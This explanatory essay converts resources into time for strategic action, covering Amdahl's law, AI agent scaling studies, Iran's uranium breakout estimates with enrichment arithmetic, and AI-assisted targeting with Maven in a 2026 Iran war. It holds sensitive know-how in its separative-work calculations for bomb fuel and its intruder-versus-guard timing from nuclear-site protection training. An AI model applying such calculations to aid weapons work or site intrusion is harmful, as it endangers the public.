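# How computing, materials and intelligence translate into the speed of strategic action

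## How a resource becomes a length of time

States, armed groups and AI systems can act only as fast as their resources allow. Military planners, arms inspectors and AI forecasters therefore convert stocks of uranium, missiles, chips, robots or skilled labour into the days, months or years an actor needs before it can act. For example, they estimate how many days a country with uranium and centrifuges would need to make a bomb, or how many months an army would need to refill its empty missile racks. They then compare the two sides' times to see whether one can act before the other can respond. Fast computers shorten some of these times, an effect the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg calls "time compression" in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018).

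From here on, "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems and make plans, in people or machines, which is how psychologists and computer scientists use the word. Armies and ministries usually use it for what spies and sensors collect, which is called "information" here. An actor with any amount of intelligence can still lack information, for example while it waits three days for a satellite to pass over.

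### Four calculations

The simplest conversion treats a task as a pile of work:

time = lead time + work / rate

Lead time is the delay between ordering something and receiving the first unit, regardless of the size of the order. Suppose an army orders 600 missiles from a factory that needs 24 months to deliver the first and then produces 50 a month. The order takes 24 + 12 = 36 months. A second production line halves the 12 months of production but doesn't change the lead time, so doubling capacity shortens the wait by only a sixth. Uranium enrichment fits the formula unusually well, because engineers have a standard unit for the work and know fairly well how much each centrifuge contributes. For large weapons, lead time tends to make up most of the wait. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory,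 gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031. The paper adds that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

A second calculation deals with tasks that speed up only in part. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to it: if nothing can speed up a share s of a task, the whole can never become more than 1/s times faster. When the remaining work goes k times faster,

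speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If a military operation takes 100 days, 40 for planning and 60 for moving things, a staff that plans ten times faster needs 4 + 60 = 64 days. Planning instantly would save only four more days, so faster planning can speed up the whole operation by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. Amdahl's original argument, in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), was against expecting too much from computers with many processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the work in real programs was unavoidably sequential. He thought programmers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that parallel machines would reach at most five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

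The fixed share usually comes from a chain of steps that must follow one another. The longest such chain is the critical path, and no amount of parallel work can make a task shorter than this. Sandberg illustrates it with addition. One processor needs about a thousand steps to add a thousand numbers. With a processor for every number, pairs of numbers can be added at the same time, then pairs of the results, and the job ends after ten rounds. Calculating the paths of three bodies pulling on one another cannot be sped up this way, because each position depends on the one before.

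The length of a critical path depends on the method used. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that many problems, including many-body mechanics and decisions that build on earlier decisions, are inherently serial. But it concedes that most cases of such a problem that occur in practice may not be serial, and that a parallel method may reach an approximate answer that is good enough. Sandberg similarly concedes that circuit designers solve logic puzzles every day that have no known efficient general solution. The 60 days of moving things therefore apply to only one way of doing the operation. They would not limit an enemy who works out how to do it without moving anything, and Amdahl's law cannot predict whether that will happen.

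Some resources make more of themselves. For these the usual formula is growth by doubling:

N = N0 × 2^(t/D)

Here N0 is the starting quantity, t the time that has passed and D the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Solving for time gives t = D × log2(N/N0). A thousand robots that double every six months become a million after ten doublings, or five years. Starting with ten thousand robots brings the date forward by only 20 months, while halving the doubling time brings it forward by two and a half years. The doubling time therefore matters more than the starting quantity, but the formula assumes that it stays constant for the whole period, which isn't always true. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, a neural network that runs weather simulations 45,000 times faster than older methods. This change of method delivered the gain in the early 2020s, whereas hardware alone,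 doubling in speed every 18 months, would have needed fifteen and a half doublings and delivered it around 2045.

The last calculation sets two clocks against each other:

an attack succeeds if attack time < detection time + response time

All three are durations. The attack and detection clocks start at the attacker's first move, and the response clock starts at the alarm. Engineers who guard nuclear sites have worked this out in detail. The training text *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2007) defines a "critical detection point" as the last sensor on the intruder's route where an alarm still gives the guards enough time to respond before the intruder finishes. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory work backwards from the intruder's exit. The intruder needs 30 seconds to reach the fence and 10 to get over it, so an alarm that first sounds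 during that run leaves the guards at most 40 of the 100 seconds they need. A wall adds its full delay to the guards' time only if the intruder reaches it after the first sensor, because a wall before the sensor delays the attack and the detection equally.

Real sensors miss things, so Sandia's trainees work with probabilities. If there are two independent sensors before the critical point and each catches half of all intruders, the guards arrive in time in 75% of cases. If they then win 80% of the fights, the defenses on that route are 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% effective. The site is only as well protected as its worst route. Speed affects both factors, because the odds in the fight depend on when each group of guards arrives as well as on numbers and weapons. According to the Sandia text, working analysts also simulate whole attacks.

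### Number, speed and quality of thought

The example of the 100-day operation did not explain how planning could become ten times faster. An actor with more computing can run more copies of an AI system in parallel, run each copy faster, or get better decisions by using a larger model or letting it reason for longer. How well extra copies substitute for faster ones depends on the task, and on some tasks extra copies make the result worse. Forecasts often ignore these differences and group all three uses together as "compute", as if a thousand copies were equivalent to one copy running a thousand times faster.

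*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of this. It compared single AI agents (language models that plan and use tools) with several kinds of team in 260 set-ups, always with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which can be split into parts, the best kind of team beat the single agent by 80.8%. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages, and each has only part of the computing budget. The models date from 2025, so the exact percentages have surely changed. The gap between divisible and sequential work seems likelier to last, because it follows from the structure of the tasks.

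Even divisible work has a floor. Subtasks done one after another take the sum of their times, and subtasks done in parallel take as long as the slowest worker, which is how *SquidAgent* (2026) decides whether splitting a job is worth it. (Its designers gave up on asking language models how long a subtask would take. The models tend to answer with the time a human engineer would need.)

Copies can also make extra attempts at the same problem. Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians who spend a year and perhaps a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. As they note, this works only where answers are easy to check. It also depends on each attempt's chance of success, and they admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents would find.

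*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 12 long tasks, from formal proofs to writing software exploits, with an automatic checker scoring each attempt. The experiments used a fairly small model and a budget of 100 agents. When the agents worked alone, adding more of them soon stopped improving the results. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and better than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. At equal cost, the small teams beat a frontier model on half the tasks. This suggests that using more agents can make up for a weaker model perhaps half the time, provided an automatic checker can recognise a good answer.

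Better answers can also take longer. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) studies a method in which an AI model learns from each round of attempts before it starts the next. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this method took 1,201 seconds, while making 128 attempts in parallel and taking a majority vote took 366. An actor in a race may well prefer the faster answer, even if it is worse.

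The speed of thought hardly matters when an AI agent must wait for a slow tool after every step. *Timely Machine* (2026) treats this case, in which the number of steps the agent can take is roughly the time available divided by the time the tool takes. If the tool is a rocket test that takes a day, a month allows about thirty tries, whether the AI thinks for a second or a minute between them. Better thinking still helps a lot, because the agent has to learn something from each try.

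### Faster than what?

Sandberg's paper starts from the observation that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, because an event is fast only relative to another event. It then lists the ways speed can be valuable. The most important for strategy is getting one thing done before another happens. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shock wave reaches them, and it would be useless if it were slightly slower than the wave. In a car crash, the electronics have 15 to 30 milliseconds to determine whether to fire the airbag. They were fast enough by the early 1970s, and faster chips since then have mostly made the decision more refined. The value of speed therefore jumps when it becomes enough to reverse the order of two events. The same applies to the race inequality, where a day saved is worth a great deal if it changes the result and little otherwise.

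Sandberg uses empires as his political example. A capital loses its provinces if they can rebel and dig in before its army arrives, which is why distant governors tend to have troops and the authority to use them. He also uses the example of missiles. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. The paper is conceptual and measures none of this, but the examples are convincing.

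Physical delays limit how quickly a faster computer can act. A command takes time to reach the system it controls, the response takes time to come back, and many physical systems respond more slowly the larger they are. A controller that runs a thousand times faster does not turn a ship any sooner; it only runs through a thousand times as many processor cycles during the turn. Fast computation therefore helps most with small, nearby systems.

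Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, applies a version of this to weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A new weapon starts with a battlefield observation and passes through ideas, basic research, design, testing and manufacture. Lavelle expects AI to make the ideas and much of the design abundant. But a laboratory must still make the new material, only wind tunnels, test ranges and high-temperature chambers can show whether the design works, and then a factory has to retool. He wants the United States to build more of these facilities now. Yet he also suggests that human-level AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, which his own argument makes hard to believe. If testing and retooling take four years of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take four years even if design were perfect and instant.

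The reply to Lavelle is that computers can take over some of the testing. FourCastNet is one example. Generous and colleagues give another, in which AI methods found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, a task that would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. This shortens the search a great deal, but samples of a material such as armour plate still have to be made, so the cap on physical weapons probably rises without going away. There may be hardly any cap on weapons that consist only of software or mathematics. Generous and colleagues describe defence planning in terms of two clocks, one for a country's own weapons programmes and one for the science available to its enemies. They say the clocks used to keep step and expect AI to make them diverge, which would most benefit attackers whose ideas don't need a factory.

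Acting faster also means acting on less information. A decision can't come before the evidence for it, and a sensor that samples more often catches less light or sound in each sample, until the signal is lost in noise. Sandberg suggests that when computers are fast, the real limit on decision speed may be how much uncertainty the decider will accept. In 2013, for example, the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 40 years before. Trading algorithms reacted as though it were news, because checking would have taken too long, and the oil price jumped.

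John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed a military version of the idea that relative speed decides the outcome. He described each side in a fight as going through a repeating loop in which it observes, orients itself (interprets what it sees using its training and experience), decides and acts. In the briefings collected in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), he advised working at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, inside the adversary's loop, so that the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

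According to the foreword to the Brown and Osinga volume, readers of Boyd have often focused on speed and ignored the rest of his theory. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, adds that a quick decision can be bad or badly timed, and doubts that a model of two fighter pilots scales up to strategy. The side with the slower loop can even win. In an example from the essay *Speed versus Quickness*, one side cycles faster, but the other sets the pace because it can observe how its opponent understands the situation.

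AI-assisted targeting has given this dispute practical consequences. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026) describes how a run of successful strikes can keep a unit acting on an outdated picture of the enemy, a risk that grows as the cycles shorten. White (2026), of the US Army War College, sees the loop shrinking to "predict-act", in which software forecasts the enemy's move and, above a preset level of confidence, acts without a human decision. He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes. He wants commanders to set the confidence levels before fighting starts, close to certainty in an unclear crisis and lower for defence against incoming fire, and to make the software default to restraint when its forecast is uncertain.

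## Iran's uranium and the time to a bomb

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is the best-developed example of converting a material into time. Nearly all the published estimates concern Iran. Inspectors spent years counting its uranium and centrifuges, and in 2015 governments negotiated an agreement around the resulting estimates. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with it again eight months later.

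### Feed, product and tails

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. To raise the share, a plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The gas that goes in, called the feed, comes out as an enriched product and a depleted waste called tails.

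No uranium disappears on the way, so the feed weighs as much as the product and tails together, and the same holds for the uranium-235 alone. This fixes the quantities. Suppose a plant wants 100 kg of product at 90%, starts from feed at 54% and leaves 0.3% in the tails:

feed = 100 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.54 − 0.003) = 167 kg

The other 67 kg are tails. The effort comes in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the work needed to enrich uranium. Each stream has a value per kilogram that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

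V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

A half-and-half mixture has a value of zero, and the value rises towards either pure isotope. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

In the example, that makes 100 × 1.758 + 67 × 5.771 − 167 × 0.013, or about 560 SWU.

These are the assumptions of Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. After the strikes of June 2025 it estimated how long a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges would take to make fuel for five bombs, at 20 kg each. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reports Iran's best material as enriched "up to" 60%, so Iran Watch cautiously counts it as 54%. It marks down the 5% material in the same way.)

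| Starting material | Feed | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60% | 167 kg | 560 SWU | 15 days |
| Uranium at 5% | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days |

Dividing the work by the time in each row gives roughly 39 SWU a day, apart from some rounding up in the first row. Iran Watch got that rate by adding up the capacity of the centrifuges. It assumed 2,436 machines of two models, each machine doing 4 SWU a year, and 696 of a newer model, each doing 6.6. Together they do 14,338 SWU a year, or 39.28 a day. The plant is the same in all three rows, so only the starting material accounts for the difference between two weeks and sixteen months. With a third of the machines, the plant would need 45 days to turn 60% uranium into fuel for the five bombs.

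The last step from 60% takes 560 of the 19,464 SWU, less than 3% of the total. Enriching to 60% therefore takes about 97% of the work, and enriching to just 5% takes 69%. The early steps take the most work because they remove nearly all the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while 60% uranium has only two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235.

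These results depend on two choices by the analyst. The first is how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, since a plant with plenty of feed can save work by leaving more. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) allows 1% in the tails and calculates that the same five bombs would take 480 SWU. The second choice, the amount of uranium per bomb, matters more. The usual benchmark is a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235, or nearly 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to The Washington Institute. Iran Watch assumes less uranium per bomb, so it counts enough for twelve bombs in the 409 kg of 60% enriched uranium that Iran had in May 2025, while the IAEA counts enough for about ten in a slightly larger stock. All of these times are minimums because the calculation assumes that the centrifuges run continuously and without faults.

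### From a year to less than a week

The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest model and 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran's breakout time was two or three months before the deal. Under the limits it would have been at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The limits would have begun to expire in January 2026.

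The formula comes close to that official figure. Iran's oldest centrifuges have managed about 0.8 SWU a year each, so 5,060 of them do about 4,050. Fuel for one bomb, starting from natural uranium, takes a fifth of the 19,464 SWU in the table, or about 3,900. That is just under a year's work. (The small stock of enriched uranium that the deal permitted would have saved some of it.)

After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. By March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week. In September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 12 days, as The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reported. The institute found that the time had shortened even though Iran had slowed its production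 of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock. Its figure isn't directly comparable with the government's. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week". Lincy and Milhollin, using data from the same month, put the combined capacity of Iran's two main plants at 130 SWU a day. At that rate, enriching the fuel for five bombs would in theory take a little under four days, which they rounded up to about a week.

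Iran's new centrifuges account for the smaller part of the fall in breakout time. They raised the enrichment rate from about 11 SWU a day under the deal to 130, a factor of 12. Starting from uranium enriched to 60% instead of natural uranium cut the work for one bomb from about 3,900 SWU to 112, a factor of 35. A return to the deal would have reversed much of this, since Iran would have had to give up the stock and the machines. But State Department officials thought a breakout would still have taken less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and could use them in a breakout.

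### What the strikes changed

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June with its largest conventional bombs. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

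As far as anyone outside Iran knows, the bombing destroyed little of the uranium. Part of the stock lay in tunnels at Isfahan, which the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told Congress were too deep for even the largest American bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, the United States instead fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances. So the attack removed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium but left the stock, on which Iran had already done 97% of the enrichment work.

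Iran may also have uncounted centrifuges, because inspectors have not been able to monitor its production of them since February 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10% more advanced centrifuges than it installed after that date, it has over 1,300 in storage. Nearly 4,000 more were installed but idle at the bombed plants, and some may be salvageable.

When the number of centrifuges is unknown, the enrichment rate can't be calculated, and most of the estimate is lead time, the time needed to build a hidden plant, which Iran Watch's table leaves out. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, considers two cases. If Iran could still reach its whole stock and had spare centrifuges, it might take six weeks to install enough of them and then five to ten days to enrich for one bomb, so the paper estimates breakout at one to three months. If the more highly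 enriched uranium was lost, Iran would have to start again from low-enriched material and build a larger plant, which would take at least six to twelve months. The Arms Control Association's worst case was only weeks, assuming a small hidden plant already existed and had received some of the 60% uranium. These estimates use the same physics but differ in their assumptions about what survived.

Public claims about the damage were even harder to compare. An early Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback at months, a Pentagon spokesman later cited one to two years, and the director of national intelligence said Iran would need "years" to rebuild the three sites. As the Arms Control Association objected, Iran doesn't have to rebuild all three to make a bomb, so the last estimate measures something different from the others.

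The war that began on 28 February 2026 did little to change the estimates. American strikes concentrated on conventional forces and arms factories, while Israel hit a few nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant. A Reuters report of May 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, gave the American estimate of the time Iran would need for a complete weapon, rather than for the uranium alone. Before June 2025, the estimate was three to six months. It rose to between nine months and a year after the strikes that month, and stayed there through two months of the new war. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, was not surprised, because the recent American strikes had not prioritized nuclear targets. He added that, as far as he knew, Iran still had all its uranium,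 probably in places American bombs couldn't reach.

The Institute for Science and International Security was more impressed, finding that the destruction of facilities and the killing of key staff had dealt a major setback to Iran's ability to build a weapon, as Vilches Arguello (2026) reported in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. David Albright, who runs the institute, argues that bombs can destroy know-how, though not knowledge, and that the deaths of leading scientists make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. His argument is plausible, but the effect is very hard to express in months. An American estimate of nine months to a year could be right about how fast Iran could assemble a device without showing whether the device would explode.

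All these estimates start from the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification* reported that the agency has never been able to verify that figure. A year later the agency told its member states that it could give no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. The IAEA believes that about half the 60% uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

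### The rest of the bomb

At the end of breakout, Iran would have enriched uranium in the form of a gas. To make a weapon, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal and fit it into a working explosive device. To deliver the weapon by missile, it would also have to make the device small and sturdy enough. Before the strikes of June 2025, US analysts reportedly estimated that Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three more months to build a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign spy agency, reportedly estimated 15 days for a crude device.

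According to CSIS, the American and Israeli governments shared much of their information and agreed that Iran could enrich quickly. But the Americans estimated the time Iran would need to build a weapon it could launch, including testing and a delivery system, while the Israelis estimated the time to a first device of any kind. The Americans also wanted conclusive signs of weapons work before they raised the alarm. Israel had missed the Hamas attack of October 2023 and preferred to be warned early, even on weaker evidence.

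Mossad's figure of fifteen days is possible only under generous assumptions. The enrichment would have taken several days. The IAEA estimates that converting weapons-grade uranium into metal takes one to three weeks, if a suitable facility is available. That leaves almost no time for assembly, so Iran would have needed every other part finished, tested and waiting. Lincy and Milhollin found ample evidence that Iran had worked on those parts, mostly before 2004, but no conclusive evidence that it had succeeded. IAEA reports suggest that it had neither a viable design nor a suitable detonation system. The Arms Control Association expected a crude device to take months and a missile warhead a year or more. The fifteen-day figure therefore makes more sense as a worst case for a government that fears being surprised than as a forecast.

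Iran can work on the rest of a bomb while it enriches the uranium, so the slower of the two tasks determines the time to a bomb. In 2015 US agencies thought that each would take about a year, which put a bomb about a year away. In April 2022 a State Department official still gave about a year for the rest of the work, although the uranium by then needed only a week or so. By the government's figures, breakout time had fallen by about 98% while the time to a bomb had hardly changed. Later estimates of the total were somewhat shorter. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions.

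Critics say that politicians have confused the time needed to enrich uranium with the time needed to build a bomb. In March 2026, days into the new war, President Trump suggested that Iran had been two to four weeks from a nuclear weapon. Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026) traced the figure to a probable misunderstanding, since Iran would have needed about a few weeks to enrich its whole stock with all its plants working, and by then the plants were in ruins. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation at the Middlebury Institute, saw no evidence that Iran was close to a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein thought it conceivable that Iran had secretly come that close but wanted much better evidence before a war.

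The critics have to allow for the possibility that Iran might skip the last enrichment step. According to the physicist Edwin Lyman, the 60% uranium might be usable in a handful of bombs without further enrichment. These bombs would be heavier and harder to deliver, and in June 2025 Lincy and Milhollin thought Iran was unlikely to build them because it could reach 90% so quickly. That reason is weaker now that the known centrifuges are gone.

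### Warning time

The best defence of breakout time is that it was designed to show how long other countries would have to respond, not when Iran would have a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". Inspectors can watch a declared enrichment plant, but they are much less likely to notice a small laboratory where engineers test explosives. Once weapons-grade uranium has left the plant for an unknown workshop, the outside world may have lost its best chance to intervene, even if the weapon is still a year away. On this view, breakout time is the attack time in the race inequality, and it is long enough if it exceeds the combined time for detection and response.

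By this standard, the fall from a year to a week was a loss, even though the bomb was hardly any closer. In a year, inspectors can report, governments can argue, and sanctions or an attack can follow. A week might be enough for an air strike if inspectors came often and governments had already decided what to do. The Arms Control Association argued that the IAEA's frequent visits to the plants would still have exposed a breakout in early 2025. Lincy and Milhollin were more concerned because the agency no longer had daily access.

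The measure also covers only the plants that inspectors know about. US agencies long thought Iran more likely to make bomb fuel at a secret site, and Lincy and Milhollin note that no country has ever diverted material under inspection and rushed to build a weapon. For this reason, the April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper states that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure" Iran's nuclear weapons capability. It also quotes a State Department official who called the timeline useful for setting negotiating goals and "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". The measure was therefore chosen partly for presentation, because a single number of months is much easier to defend in public than a judgement about secret sites.

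Since June 2025 an Iranian dash for a bomb has become even harder to detect. Iran has kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran needs from days to months, but they also ended the inspections that would have raised the alarm, and it is not obvious that the gain outweighs the loss. Spies and satellites can provide some of the information that inspectors did. Israel's strikes showed how thoroughly its agents had penetrated the programme, and Iran Watch assumes that each extra day of secret work adds some risk of discovery. But remote evidence is often ambiguous. Israeli agencies believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into a site called Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). CSIS studied six years of images of the mountain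 and could neither confirm nor refute the claim, The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported. Its analysts thought the continuing construction suggested that the site wasn't yet ready for enrichment.

These calculations leave out the decision to build a bomb. Iran spent more than three years within weeks of having enough weapons-grade uranium for one, but inspectors never found that it had accumulated any. That restraint may not last, because US agencies believe that the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Diplomacy is not moving quickly. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, and on 12 November 2026 Trump said that the United States didn't need a deal.

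The next day the IAEA reported that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, when the bombing started. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it contains uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA has also noted regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and is presumably worried that Iran is moving uranium from there to the plant. The agency has asked for access so that it can count the uranium.

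## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 Iran war was the first in which the United States used AI on a large scale to process targets. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, software that shows information from satellites, drones and other sensors on one screen and helps officers turn it into strike orders. Commanders say AI tools cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, but aircraft and missiles fly no faster than before. Two American missiles destroyed a school on the first day, and the war left most of Iran's enriched uranium in place.

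The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases the same day, and soon began attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for Gulf oil. The main American air campaign lasted 38 days. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, and Trump later extended it, but the US Navy also began blockading Iran's ports. In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that lifted the blockade and allowed 60 days for a final agreement. Three weeks later, after attacks on ships in the strait, the United States struck 80 Iranian targets and Trump declared the ceasefire over (Xinhua, *Timeline*, 2026). He restored the blockade on 13 July, and the 60 days ran out in August without a deal. Direct fighting slowed in the autumn. On 9 November Trump called the war "militarily,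 effectively over" (Goel, *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*), although the blockade and the attacks on shipping continued.

### From detection to strike

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In the American kill chain, a target traditionally passes from analysts and imagery specialists to targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and finally launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which builds Maven, called the process "very bureaucratic" in an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Maven saves time at four points in the chain, all before launch.

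Targeting starts with detection, and drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Maven's computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person then confirms or rejects the label. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reported that, as of 2024, the models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in military tests, against 84% for human analysts. At that accuracy they were mainly useful for showing people where to look, though they have probably improved since.

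Maven also saves time by combining sources. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Before Maven, analysts moved between separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that they spent 97% of their time collecting data and about 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, Amdahl's law implies that instant collection would make an analyst at most 33 times faster, and collecting ten times faster would make the analyst about eight times faster.

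Maven then lists the aircraft and missiles within reach of the target and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer can send the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems.

Language models came last and let officers ask questions in ordinary English, summarise reports, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible plans. Officers were using Anthropic's Claude for this work when the war began, although the Pentagon had ordered its removal after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Daily use of the language tools peaked at about 20 billion tokens during the air campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is heavy use, but the Pentagon declined to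 give specific examples of what the tools produced.

AI-assisted targeting does not shorten a weapon's flight. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 900 km/h, so it takes about an hour to reach a target 900 km away. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. For most weapons, only the steps before launch can be shortened that much.

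### How many targets

The best-known measure of Maven's benefit comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24. A targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller cell needed about a hundredth of the people, but the comparison doesn't show that it was faster, and an exercise lacks much of the confusion of a war. Tech Brew later wrote that AI had "apparently" cut the team to about 20 in Iran, but that figure seems to come from the exercises.

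An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson for her book on Maven that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. The reported rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000 matches these multiples. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* gives a higher figure for the software, up to 1,000 target nominations an hour. These figures describe how many targets the system could process, and outsiders cannot check them.

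The American government's counts of actual strikes are much lower. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Pigman cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, it could have handled the whole campaign's list in less than three days, so something other than processing set the pace of strikes for most of the war.

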